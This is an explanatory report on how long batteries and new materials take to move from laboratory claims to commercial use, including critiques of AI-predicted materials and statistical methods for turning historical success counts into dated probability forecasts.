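Even a cell that other laboratories can reproduce is still far from mass production. The IEA estimates that most battery plants can take more than five years from opening to approach their planned output. New producers often throw away a large share of what they make, and to compete today they need a yield (the share of cells fit for sale) above 90%. If a cell costs $50 to make, each saleable cell costs about $56 at a 90% yield and $100 at 50%. Low yields can therefore keep a battery expensive for years even if its ingredients are cheap.

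Announced factory capacity overstates production, sometimes by a wide margin. Excluding joint ventures with Asian firms, North American companies owned over 35% of US battery capacity in 2025 but made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. In *How can innovation help secure future battery markets and mineral supplies?*, the IEA warns companies and governments against building a strategy on possible breakthroughs, because without an efficient manufacturing base even promising ones may reach commercial scale too slowly to matter.

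### Lithium-ion batteries since 1973

Lithium-ion is the most successful modern battery, but it took decades to develop. Research began after the 1973–74 oil crisis, mostly in publicly funded laboratories in the United States, Europe and Japan, according to IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026). Governments wanted electric vehicles to reduce oil imports. The British government funded the first patent, in 1981, according to IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026). Japanese researchers patented the first pre-commercial prototype in 1986, and Sony began selling a commercial product in 1991.

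The first customers were electronics companies. Pasternack recounts in *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* that Sony used the cells in its Handycam video cameras. Camera buyers were willing to pay the high early price for a light battery, but drivers were not. Nissan built a lithium-ion prototype car in 1996 and produced another model, the Altra, at commercial scale two years later, but few people wanted one. Tesla's Roadster followed in 2008 at over $100,000. Nissan launched the Leaf in 2010, and it became the first electric car to sell more than 100,000 units.

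The first product went on sale 5 years after the 1986 prototype, and the first mass-market car launched 24 years after it. A prediction in 1986 that the battery would be on sale within a decade would have been right for the first product but 14 years too early for cars, the purpose for which governments had funded the research.

Adjusted for inflation, cell prices fell by about 80% between 2000 and 2010 and by 97% between 2000 and 2025, an average of about 13% a year over the full period. Annual demand grew almost a thousandfold from 2000 to 2025, or roughly ten doublings, so prices fell by about 30% on average with each doubling. Larger factories made cells cheaper, and cheaper cells increased demand.

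The Chinese government created much of that demand. It introduced subsidies for car buyers in 2013 and a tax exemption in 2014, and annual electric-vehicle sales in China rose from under 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016. From 2015 to 2019, buyers qualified for a subsidy only if the battery came from an approved supplier, all of them Chinese. The number of battery manufacturers in China peaked at 217 in 2016. Today the country's two largest produce more than half of the world's batteries. Even a forecaster who was certain in 2016 that Chinese batteries would succeed would have had poor odds of picking a future market leader.

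Lithium-ion prices have been falling, so a cell with a rival chemistry that would have been cheaper when a laboratory announced it may be more expensive by the time a factory can make it. Prices may not keep falling, however. The IEA notes that today's record-low prices partly reflect losses among the companies that make electrode materials, and that these losses are unlikely to last.

### Sodium-ion batteries: four decades, then a quick start

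Sodium-ion batteries took almost 40 years to get from the laboratory to their first storage installation in 2019, while lithium-ion took less than half as long to reach its first product. One likely reason is that sodium-ion had no early use like Sony's Handycam camcorder, since its lower energy density makes it a poor choice for small electronics. Its main attraction is avoiding lithium, which matters little when lithium is cheap. Interest grew sharply after lithium prices spiked in 2022, and the first sodium-ion car followed in late 2023.

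The scale-up since then has been fast for the field. CATL unveiled a sodium-ion cell, Naxtra, in April 2025 and called it the first that could be mass-produced. In February 2026 CATL and the carmaker Changan unveiled the Nevo A06, which Joule Post describes as the first mass-production passenger car with a sodium-ion pack. In June 2026 CATL said it expected its sodium-ion storage shipments to total 1 gigawatt-hour by the end of the year, with global deliveries to begin in June 2027.

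These quantities are still small. Electric vehicles alone used about 1,200 GWh of batteries in 2025, and global sodium-ion manufacturing capacity is just over 1% of lithium-ion capacity. Some of the larger plans are not yet orders. CATL and the German storage company INTILION intend to install 3 GWh in German-speaking countries over five years, but Monika (2026) reports in *CATL, INTILION plan 3-GWh sodium-ion storage rollout in Europe* that they have signed only a memorandum of understanding.

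CATL describes its cell's energy density as comparable to LFP's, but it is about 15% lower than that of the best LFP cells. The company also claims a life of more than 10,000 cycles without giving the test conditions. Cycle life depends heavily on temperature, charging speed and how far the cell discharges each time, so the figure is hard to compare with those for other cells.

Price will probably decide how far sodium-ion spreads, and no pack price has appeared yet. Lithium prices doubled in the year to early 2026 but remained about 70% below their 2022 peak, and the IEA judges that sodium-ion can't yet undercut LFP in most uses. Very cold places are an exception, since the newest sodium-ion cells keep about 90% of their capacity at −40°C. Elsewhere, much depends on the price of lithium, which sodium-ion companies can't control. Natron Energy, an American sodium-ion company, has already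 shut down. CATL can wait because it also sells lithium-ion batteries, and for a company that size sodium-ion is insurance against the next lithium price spike.

### Solid-state batteries and their missed dates

Replacing the liquid electrolyte with a solid removes a flammable ingredient and may also allow an electrode of pure lithium metal. The usual graphite electrode holds only one lithium ion for every six carbon atoms, while pure lithium needs no carbon and can store about ten times as much charge. Companies have therefore promised longer range and greater safety, but the IEA says nobody has yet demonstrated these advantages in real-world use.

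The term "solid-state battery" covers several designs. Semi-solid cells, some of which use a soft polymer that has to stay at 60–90°C, are already on sale. Most of the claimed benefits come from all-solid cells, which are at the prototype stage. A forecast that "a solid-state car will go on sale by 2027" could therefore be true or false depending on the design, so a good endpoint specifies the design.

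Companies have a poor record of meeting their deadlines for all-solid cells. The earlier targets below, and CATL's current plan, come from Live in the Future's *8 Companies Promised Solid-State Batteries by 2025* (2026), an unsigned online tally that deserves some caution. Toyota's current plan comes from the IEA, QuantumScape's plan comes from Hively's *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology* (2026), and Samsung SDI's plan comes from Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026).

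| Company | Earlier target | Plan as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Demonstration at the 2020 Olympics | First car by 2028 |
| QuantumScape | Cells for Volkswagen by 2024 | Production from 2027 |
| CATL | Mass production in 2025–26 | Limited production in 2027, mass production around 2030 |
| Samsung SDI | Production by 2027 | Mass production in the second half of 2027 |

Toyota, QuantumScape and CATL have all missed their earlier targets or look certain to. Samsung SDI hasn't changed its target date, which is still in the future. Hyundai has also pushed back its solid-state plans, according to Electrek (2025).

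Live in the Future calculates an average slip of 4.1 years and concludes that today's promises for 2027 will be met in 2031, but the evidence is too thin to support this. The article gives a numerical slip for only three companies, and the average doesn't follow from them. Several of the eight companies in its title never promised anything by 2025; by the article's own account, Samsung SDI's original date was 2027. Toyota's slip of "7+ years" compares the date of a planned demonstration at the Olympics with the date of car production. Toyota tested a prototype in 2021, and the Olympics took place a year late, so the demonstration was roughly a year behind schedule. The delays are also ongoing, so they could end up longer than any of these figures.

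Manufacturing seems to be the main obstacle for solid-state batteries. *Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) reviewed five leading programmes in September 2026 and found that each had working cells in a laboratory or test vehicle, but none had a factory-scale line making them for sale. Solid-state packs also have to keep their cells under higher pressure than lithium-ion packs do. CATL has so far reached 20 ampere-hours per cell, according to *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (Johnson, 2026), while many of the cells in today's electric cars hold over 100.

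The Korean manufacturer LG Energy Solution also considers large cells the hard part. Popa (2026), in *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant*, reports that LG thinks solid-state cars are a decade away. *Solid-state batteries for electric vehicles*, published earlier by the research institute Fraunhofer ISI, listed LG as planning solid-state production from 2030. Both dates could prove right, because LG expects the batteries to be used in smartphones long before cars, as lithium-ion batteries were.

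The first cars with solid-state batteries are likely to be expensive. Toyota will introduce its cells in a Lexus supercar, according to Carscoops' *New Lexus Supercar To Debut Toyota's Solid-State Batteries* (2026). The Chinese firm BYD plans a first car in 2027 and mass production from 2030. The IEA expects solid-state batteries to stay in premium models until the first half of the 2030s. A forecaster could reasonably give poor odds to a mass-market all-solid car by 2030 but good odds to a first all-solid car of any kind by the end of 2028, since several large companies are aiming for it and only one has to succeed.

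Announcements from small companies also need a check on what the product actually is. Pasternack reports that in June 2026 the battery researcher Ryan Hughes and outside experts presented evidence that Donut Lab's "solid-state" cell was a high-performance lithium-ion cell with liquid inside. Even an accurate energy-density figure would not settle that dispute, because it doesn't show whether a cell contains liquid.

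### How long successful energy technologies took

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues traced 13 technologies from invention to widespread use, including cars, mobile phones, solar panels, nuclear power and lithium-ion batteries for consumer products. They measured the time from the first laboratory test or working prototype until the number of units in use, or the installed capacity for power stations, first reached 20% of its peak. For technologies still growing, they used the latest figure in place of the peak.

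The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 years for flat-screen LCD televisions to 69 for the car. The four ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and energy-using products. Products that replaced an existing one took a median of 27 years, and those that created a new market took 35.5. Replacements can use existing infrastructure and habits, which may explain the difference, though each group has only four or five cases.

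Gross and colleagues chose only technologies that had succeeded, because they needed good data and wanted examples that policymakers would recognise. This survivorship bias means the median measures the delay among successes and not the chance of success. The median also slightly understates that delay, because it counts LED lights as taking 24 years, although they made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the endpoint. Without them, the median of the other 12 technologies is 35.5 years.

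Technologies that are still growing also look faster in this kind of study than they will in hindsight. Lithium-ion batteries took 27 years in the data, from 1979 to 2006. But annual deployment across all uses, including cars and power grids, rose more than sixfold between 2020 and 2025, so in 2020 it was still under a fifth of its 2025 level. By that measure, the 27 years becomes more than 40.

"Widespread" use also means a fifth of each technology's own peak, which may be small. If sodium-ion batteries peaked at 2% of the battery market, they would reach "widespread" use at 0.4%. The five replacement products took a median of 15 years to go from first sale to a fifth of their peak, with LED lights again counted too early. Fifteen years from the first sodium-ion car is 2038, which is a reasonable but rough central date if sodium-ion succeeds, though the data don't show whether it will.

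### A catalogue that includes stalled technologies

The IEA's catalogue of energy technologies corrects part of this bias, because analysts keep tracking technologies that have stalled. Since 2020, about 40% of its pre-commercial designs have moved up at least one level, compared with 20% of the technologies that were already at TRL 9. Assuming a constant rate over five years, a pre-commercial design has about a 10% chance of moving up each year, and a technology at TRL 9 has a little over 4%. At the slower rate, half of the technologies at TRL 9 would still be there after about 15 years.

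The IEA reports that technologies that depend on batteries account for almost half of those that entered large-scale deployment in the past five years. Hydrogen, carbon capture and building efficiency make up around half of the stalled technologies. Batteries have an advantage because factories make them in small identical units, so companies can redesign them quickly and costs fall with volume. Carbon-capture plants are large, and few polluters have a reason to pay for one.

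That is encouraging for batteries as a field but weaker evidence that any new battery will succeed. The successful group consists of electric vehicles, chargers, grid systems and other technologies that spread because lithium-ion did, so the same success is counted many times. The catalogue now has fourteen battery chemistries, nearly triple the number in 2020, and most of them will have to compete with lithium-ion rather than benefit from its spread. The catalogue may also omit laboratory materials that no one develops, so the 40% applies to designs that analysts already considered worth tracking.

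Neither Gross and colleagues nor the IEA counts how many battery announcements led to a product. The nearest thing to an estimate comes from Tim Holme, QuantumScape's chief technology officer, who told Pasternack that headlines about a laboratory solving the battery problem arrive about once a week and that "approximately zero of those have come true". Holme sells a rival product, and QuantumScape has spent 15 years and lost more than $3.9 billion working on solid-state cells, so his remark is an informed impression, not a base rate. A proper count would take every battery announcement from a period such as 2005 to 2010, including those from companies that later closed, and record which led to a cell on sale and which to a cell in wide use.

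## New materials: from discovery to commercial use

Materials scientists often say that a new material takes about twenty years to get from the laboratory to large-scale use. The figure fits many famous materials, but it comes from short lists of successes, which limits its value for forecasting. Nobody has tracked what became of every promising new material.

### Where the twenty-year figure comes from

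In *Bringing New Materials to Market* (1995), Tom Eagar, a materials engineer at MIT, gave nine examples of twenty-year gaps between discovery and commercial use, from the mid-nineteenth century to the late twentieth. The list can't show how common such a delay is, because it includes only materials that took twenty years, and it leaves out materials that never reached commercial use.

Later writers have mostly repeated the figure or given a longer one. The US National Research Council's *Setting the Scene* gives 15 to 20 years for a new material, compared with 2 to 5 for a consumer product. IOM3 (2023), the British professional body for materials, gives over 30 years, citing one example, the lithium-ion battery in electric vehicles.

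Quick examples are also easy to find. Researchers discovered neodymium magnets, now common in electric motors, in 1984, and manufacturers were producing them commercially by 1986. A solder made of tin, silver and copper, invented in 1994, became the worldwide standard in electronics in 2006, after the European Union and Japan acted against the use of lead. Tarascon adds the optical amplifier, which boosts signals in long glass fibres. Engineers identified the need for it in 1982 and met it seven years later. In each case somebody already wanted the new material, which suggests that existing demand shortens the wait, although these examples are as hand-picked as Eagar's.

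As with lithium-ion batteries, the delay for PVC depends on which use counts. PVC went on sale in 1938 as a coating for electric wires. PVC pipe, the plastic's biggest use in the United States by 1998, arrived in 1953, and PVC siding for houses in 1961. Measured from 1938, the delay is zero, 15 or 23 years.

The closest thing to a list of stalled materials may come from JASON (2024), a group of scientists who advise the US government. The National Science Foundation asked the group to identify classes of material that had worked in the laboratory and had known applications but had made little progress towards the market.

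A reasonable central guess is therefore that a successful material takes twenty years to reach wide use when no customer is waiting for it. The time should be shorter, perhaps by half, when a manufacturer urgently needs a replacement.

### Why good materials wait

To sell a new material, its producer has to persuade manufacturers to replace one that already works. Manufacturers test samples, then parts, and often complete products, a process called *qualification*. Carbon fibre is light and stiff, which suits aircraft, but a failed wing can kill everyone on board. The consultancy McKinsey dates the core technology to the mid-1960s and reports that it was not used much in commercial airframes for over 20 years. The Boeing 787, the first airliner built mainly from carbon fibre, entered service in 2011, about 45 years after the technology appeared. In the meantime, producers survived by selling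 to the military and to makers of sports equipment.

The customer qualifies a material made by a particular process, so a supplier that changes its furnace or raw ingredients may have to repeat the qualification tests. Most of the work remains after a laboratory makes one excellent gram, because the supplier must be able to produce tonnes of the material with the same properties every time.

Existing technologies keep improving while a new material is being developed, as lithium-ion batteries have. If a new material costs half as much as its rival when a laboratory announces it, and the rival then gets 10% cheaper every year, the advantage disappears within seven years. *Materials in the New Millennium* (National Research Council, 2001) also notes that twenty years of development leaves plenty of time for alternatives to emerge, and that few companies plan that far ahead.

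Investors dislike the wait because the return they require compounds every year. Someone who wants a return of 16% a year needs about $20 back after twenty years for every dollar invested, but only $2.10 after five. In *From academic discovery to industrial applications*, Bryce Meredig of the company Citrine Informatics estimates that an investor could put $100 million into a materials company over ten years before learning whether customers want its product. For a software company, the equivalent is about $1 million and a year or two.

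### High-temperature superconductors, 1986

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs that a ceramic could carry electricity without resistance at around −238°C, warmer than any superconductor then known. Other groups confirmed the result within the year. Early in 1987 American researchers found a related ceramic, YBCO, that worked at −180°C. Engineers could cool it with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that year, and enthusiasts expected levitating trains and power lines that lost no electricity.

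The ceramic superconductors discovered in 1986 turned out to be brittle, and they carry large currents only if their crystal grains line up to within a few degrees. Manufacturers took roughly two decades to learn to make good tape in long lengths, which they did by laying a very thin film of aligned ceramic on a metal ribbon. In 2008, 22 years after the discovery, the Long Island power grid in New York began using a superconducting transmission cable. Few utilities followed, since copper and aluminium are cheap and need no refrigeration. Most hospital MRI scanners still use niobium-titanium, a superconducting alloy from the 1960s.

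As of 2026, companies sell the superconducting tape mainly for powerful magnets and, to a lesser extent, for power cables. It still superconducts in magnetic fields too strong for niobium-titanium, which makes it useful for fusion reactors and research magnets. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT tested a 20-tesla magnet containing 267 kilometres of tape. Fusion companies have since become major buyers, but none of them sells electricity yet, so much of the demand for a forty-year-old discovery depends on a technology that has not been deployed.

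### Graphene, 2004

Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, at the University of Manchester in 2004 by peeling layers from graphite with sticky tape. Graphene is extremely strong and conducts electricity and heat very well. Geim and Novoselov won the Nobel Prize in Physics for this work in 2010, and in 2013 the European Union launched a ten-year, €1 billion graphene research programme.

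Graphene has not replaced silicon in computer chips, though many people hoped it would. A transistor has to switch off, and ordinary graphene always conducts because it lacks the energy gap that lets engineers stop the current in silicon. Graphene film was also a candidate for touchscreens, but manufacturers kept using indium tin oxide, which was already cheap enough.

Graphene reached the market sooner in less demanding uses. Tennis rackets containing it were in shops by 2013, and in 2018 Ford began adding small amounts to foam parts under the bonnet. As of 2026, companies sell it mostly as a powder for strengthening or protecting plastics, rubber, coatings and concrete, and as a film that spreads heat in phones. A few sell graphene sensors.

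Graphene quality has been a persistent problem. In 2018, researchers at the National University of Singapore tested powders from 60 producers and found that most contained less than 10% graphene. Much of the rest was thicker flakes of graphite. A customer who tried a bad batch could easily have concluded that graphene didn't work.

Graphene reached its first products much faster than superconducting tape reached the grid, because manufacturers can mix a little graphene powder into an existing material. But graphene usually makes an ordinary product only slightly better, while the tape lets engineers build some magnets they could not build otherwise. In 2004, it was a good forecast that a graphene product would be on sale within ten years, but not that graphene would replace silicon.

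### LK-99: a claim that lasted less than a month

On July 22, 2023, researchers in South Korea posted two papers online claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A video showed a small piece partly floating above a magnet, which many viewers took for superconducting levitation.

The recipe for LK-99 needed only common ingredients and a furnace, so laboratories around the world tried it right away. By mid-August they had explained the evidence. Ordinary magnetism could account for the partial floating. The sudden drop in resistance came from copper sulphide, an impurity whose resistance falls sharply at about the same temperature. Researchers in Germany grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found them to be insulators.

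Ekin Dogus Cubuk, co-founder of the start-up Periodic Labs, says the company's instruments would have caught the false alarm quickly because they measure a material's properties directly across a range of temperatures, according to TBPN Digest's *Periodic Labs emerges from stealth to build AI scientists for materials discovery* (2025). The original team had relied heavily on indirect signs.

When a claim is this easy to check, a forecaster gains a lot by waiting a few weeks for the result. But a material that passes may still be far from commercial use. Bednorz and Müller's superconducting ceramic passed in 1986, 22 years before the Long Island cable.

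### What happened to the investors' money

Investment records come closer to showing how often new technologies succeed, because they include companies that failed. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) uses public data on clean-energy, medical and software start-ups that received their first main round of venture funding (the "A-round") between 2006 and 2011. Venture capitalists put $25 billion into clean energy in those years and lost more than half of it. Over 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed to return the initial investment.

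Results varied widely by type of company. The table shows what A-round investors got back for each dollar.

| Type of clean-energy company | Returned per $1 invested |
|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | about $0.17 |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 |
| Software | about $3.50 |
| Financing of projects such as solar farms | $0.25 |
| Other | $0.20 |

Materials and chemicals companies lost the most money in total, over $600 million. Several of them, including Solyndra and Nanosolar, made solar panels from a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium instead of silicon. Silicon manufacturers were already producing on a huge scale with well-tested methods, and a glut of Chinese panels then sharply lowered prices. Solar power spread with silicon panels, so a correct forecast of cheap solar panels would not have made Solyndra a good bet.

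The software result depends heavily on Nest, a thermostat company that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Without Nest, the annual return on all clean-energy companies first funded in 2010 falls from 45% to −23%. A later study, which SSTI summarises, found that returns on digital energy start-ups declined after their early success.

Gaddy and colleagues counted a company that was still operating as a failure if it had gone three years without new funding or a sale. But about a fifth of the companies that returned their investors' money had gone longer than that, so the rule counts some late successes as failures. This probably lowers the results for materials companies most, since they take longest. Even so, closing the gap between 17 cents and $3.50 would take a great many late successes.

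These figures measure profit, which is an imperfect guide to deployment. A company can sell a useful material for years without repaying its investors, while some biofuel companies sold shares to the public at a good price before their technology disappointed. The study is therefore strong evidence that new materials are a poor fit for investors who want their money back within five years, but weaker evidence about how many materials people eventually use.

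### Materials that AI predicted

On November 29, 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME proposes arrangements of atoms and predicts whether each is *stable*, meaning that it won't break down into other compounds with lower energy. Standard quantum-mechanical calculations then check the predictions, and the system learns from the results. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) described the 380,000 most stable crystals as candidates to make in a laboratory.

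The GNoME paper also reported that outside researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but it doesn't show that GNoME helped anyone make one.

The same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, all of them new.

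Chemists soon objected to both claims. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, picked ten of GNoME's stable crystals at random and matched the structure of every one to a known compound or family of compounds. Many predictions put two very similar metals in separate, orderly positions, but in practice the atoms would almost certainly mix at random, producing a variation on a known material. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 18,138 entries containing radioactive elements that don't occur in usable quantities in nature. They found the method promising but saw "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could spot the mistake in some of the predicted formulas, such as H2O11.

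Palgrave was also one of the A-Lab's critics. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 43 compounds the Berkeley team claimed, including two made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They judged that two thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the software had misidentified as the ordered versions the lab was trying to make.

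The Berkeley team has since corrected its paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data and re-examined the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and leaving four uncertain. If the removed compound is also dropped from the 58 targets, the success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%, instead of 71%. The claim that the robots can follow a recipe has held up much better than the claim that they discovered new materials.

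Chemists have made some use of GNoME since then. Aykol (2024), in slides for Google DeepMind, cites a group that made new chlorides with the help of GNoME's stability predictions. The LessWrong post *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon* goes too far in saying that no new material has emerged from GNoME. Still, a few laboratory compounds is a small result from 380,000 candidates, and none is known to have reached a commercial product, though three years is too short to call that a failure.

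Stability alone doesn't tell a chemist whether a material can be made. Roughly half of the known compounds in the main database of crystal structures are unstable by this measure, yet people have made them, and a stable crystal may have no workable recipe. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical knowledge, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated. The LessWrong post puts more weight on the shortage of experimental data and expresses doubt that the best-funded start-ups are hiring enough people to collect it.

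Investors are betting that automated laboratories can fill the gap. Periodic Labs, which Cubuk co-founded after working on GNoME, raised $300 million in September 2025, according to Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*.

In an August 2026 test, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to search for materials that insulate electrically but carry heat away from computer chips. According to its *Material Discovery Bench*, every model found new candidates by calculation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, averaging four per run. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports that more than 500 candidates passed the computer screening, but a grader rated only one of their recipes plausible enough to try in a laboratory. Some of the others may be good materials with bad recipes,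 and the company is trying to make candidates in its own laboratory.

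## Turning past counts into a probability and a date

Medicine has good counts of successes and failures, energy has good records of how long the successes took, and materials science has little of either. A forecaster has to turn such data into the chance of reaching an endpoint by a given date. The arithmetic is short, but finding out what the original researchers counted is harder, and different ways of counting the same records can give answers that differ by a factor of two or more.

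### How far to trust a small count

Five of the 101 articles studied in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* led to a licensed treatment, a rate of 5%. With so few successes, chance has a large effect on the rate. Two more licences would have raised it to 7%. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100.

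The usual textbook formula for this range works badly when successes are rare. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it really captures the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, the supposed 95% interval captures it 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but only 79.2% of the time with 592. For samples above 40, they recommend a repair that the statisticians Agresti and Coull proposed. For a 95% interval, it amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the count and then applying the textbook formula. Five of 101 becomes 7 of 105, or 6.7%, and the interval is

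0.067 ± 1.96 × √(0.067 × 0.933 / 105) = 0.067 ± 0.048,

or roughly 2% to 11%. A forecaster can still use 5% as a single figure, but another study that finds 3% or 9% doesn't contradict it.

Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. The 20% approval rate for cancer therapies first tried in animals comes from three successes among 15. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues prefer Wilson's formula, which gives a range of 7% to 45% here. Even when there are no successes, the true rate may be above zero, and its upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If none of 50 battery announcements had led to a cell on sale, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

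All these formulas assume that each case succeeds or fails independently, which is often untrue. In the cancer study by Waters and Prasad, 17 of 88 articles led to adopted therapies, which gives an interval of 12% to 29%. But three of the 17 concerned dendritic cells and count as successes because of a single approval, sipuleucel-T for prostate cancer. If that drug had failed, the count would have fallen to 14. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the calculated interval.

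An interval also accounts only for sampling error. Chancellor's 6.7% comes from 10,954 drug programmes, so sampling error could shift it by only about half a percentage point. That precision doesn't help a forecaster whose drug belongs to a disease area with a very different rate.

### Multiplying the stages

Chancellor's 6.7% is the product of four pass rates. Multiplying them works because each rate is *conditional*, meaning it covers only drugs that reached that stage. The 55% for Phase III is the pass rate among drugs that had passed Phase II, and it would be much lower if companies sent every drug straight to Phase III. For a drug that has already passed a stage, the forecaster leaves out that stage's rate.

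Multiplying the success rates of each phase can give too low an approval rate when records are missing. Suppose 100 drugs enter Phase I, 40 go on to Phase II, 20 to Phase III, and 10 win approval, so the true rate is 10%. If the database is missing the Phase II records of 10 drugs that reached Phase III, it shows 30 of 100 drugs passing Phase I, 10 of 30 passing Phase II, and 10 of 20 winning approval. Multiplying these rates gives 5%, although the database still lists every approval.

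Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found a gap of this size in records for more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. Multiplying the stage rates gave an overall success rate of 6.9%. They then traced each programme from start to finish, assuming that any drug with records for Phases I and III but none for Phase II had passed Phase II, and got 13.8%.

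The higher figure is open to dispute because some drugs do skip Phase II, and Wong and colleagues count those as having passed it. Their stage rates for the traced programmes (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) also multiply to 23%, well above their own overall rate, probably because the stage rates leave out unfinished programmes while the overall rate counts many of them as failures. So one database can support 7%, 14% or 23%, depending on how one treats gaps and unfinished programmes. Chancellor's 6.7% comes from a different database, which may have smaller gaps, but for the same reason the figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

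The stage rates may also come from different generations of drugs. Chancellor reports that more than 75% of programmes passed Phase I in 2006–08 and fewer than 40% in 2021–23, so many drugs that reached Phase III in the 2010s had passed an easier Phase I than drugs face today. Multiplying the rates gives a figure like life expectancy at birth, which combines current death rates at every age although nobody will live through exactly those rates. If the Phase I rate is 40% and the other three are unchanged, the overall chance is 5.7%.

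Multiplying the success rates of successive stages is riskiest when a forecaster guesses the rates. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The main example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and multiplied them to get about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

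Yudkowsky's explanation is that people find it hard to imagine how much an early success would change their minds. Suppose, for example, that half of all battery start-ups are strong and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and pass each stage 10% of the time. Half of all the start-ups pass the first stage. Using 50% for all three stages gives a 12.5% chance of success, but the true share is 36.5%, because 90% of the start-ups that pass the first stage are strong. The pass rate among the remaining start-ups rises to 82% at the second stage and 89% at the third.

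Yudkowsky adds that people forget alternative routes to the same result and tend to choose middling probabilities, so listing more stages makes almost anything look unlikely. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) was another of Yudkowsky's examples, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely. One commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, multiplied stages all the time. The method is sound, and drug forecasts are less prone to the errors Yudkowsky describes because researchers have measured the conditional rates. For a new battery or material, most of the rates are guesses, so a forecast made by multiplying six of them deserves little weight.

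### Separating whether from when

The rule for combining whether a technology arrives with when can be written, for year *t* after an announcement, as

P(deployed by year *t*) = *p* × *F*(*t*),

where *p* is the share of cases that ever reach the endpoint and *F*(*t*) is the share of those successes that arrive within *t* years. In the cancer study, *p* is 17/88, or 19%, and the median delay is 4.4 years, so *F*(4.4) is about one half. About a tenth of the articles had led to an adopted therapy by then. Quoting the median alone would suggest that a new claim has an even chance of adoption in 4.4 years, which is five times too high.

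Statisticians call this formula a *mixture cure model*. They developed these models in the 1940s and use them mostly in medicine, for diseases in which some patients relapse and others never will. An announcement that never leads to a product corresponds to a cured patient. Economists sometimes call the formula a "split population model", and reliability engineers use the term "limited-failure population", according to *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis* (2017).

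Under this formula, if *p* is below 50%, there is no date by which deployment is more likely than not. A forecast of when a therapy will arrive then needs two parts, such as "It has a 14% chance of ever arriving, and if it does, the middle estimate is 2033." A list of probabilities for several deadlines is better still, because it is easier to score.

As time passes without deployment, the remaining chance falls. For a case that has not succeeded after *t* years, the chance that it ever will is

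*p* × (1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *p* × *F*(*t*)).

The numerator is the share of all cases that succeed late, and the denominator is the share that have not yet succeeded. If *p* is 30% and half of the eventual successes have already happened, the chance of success falls from 30% to 18%. The same calculation justifies lowering the estimate for a company that has missed its date, but only if the forecaster chose *F* before the deadline passed.

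### Recounting the cancer study

The formula's result depends on which cases go into it. A forecaster judging an experimental claim should leave out the five articles that appeared less than a year before approval, which gives 12 of 83 (14%) and a median delay of about 6.5 years.

The table gives the number of articles with an adopted therapy by each deadline, calculated from the delays that Waters and Prasad list.

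| Years after the article | All 88 articles | Without the five late ones (83) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| 10 | 14 (16%) | 9 (11%) |
| 15 | 17 (19%) | 12 (14%) |

The recount lowers the long-run chance by a quarter but halves the chance for the first five years. Someone forecasting from an article published in December 2026 would therefore start at 5% by the end of 2031, 11% by the end of 2036 and 14% by the end of 2041. The 5% is based on only four successes, with an interval of about 2% to 12%. Of the 79 cases that had not succeeded within five years, 8 succeeded later, so a therapy still without approval at that point has a 10% chance. Of the 74 that had not succeeded within ten years, 3 succeeded later, which lowers the chance to 4%.

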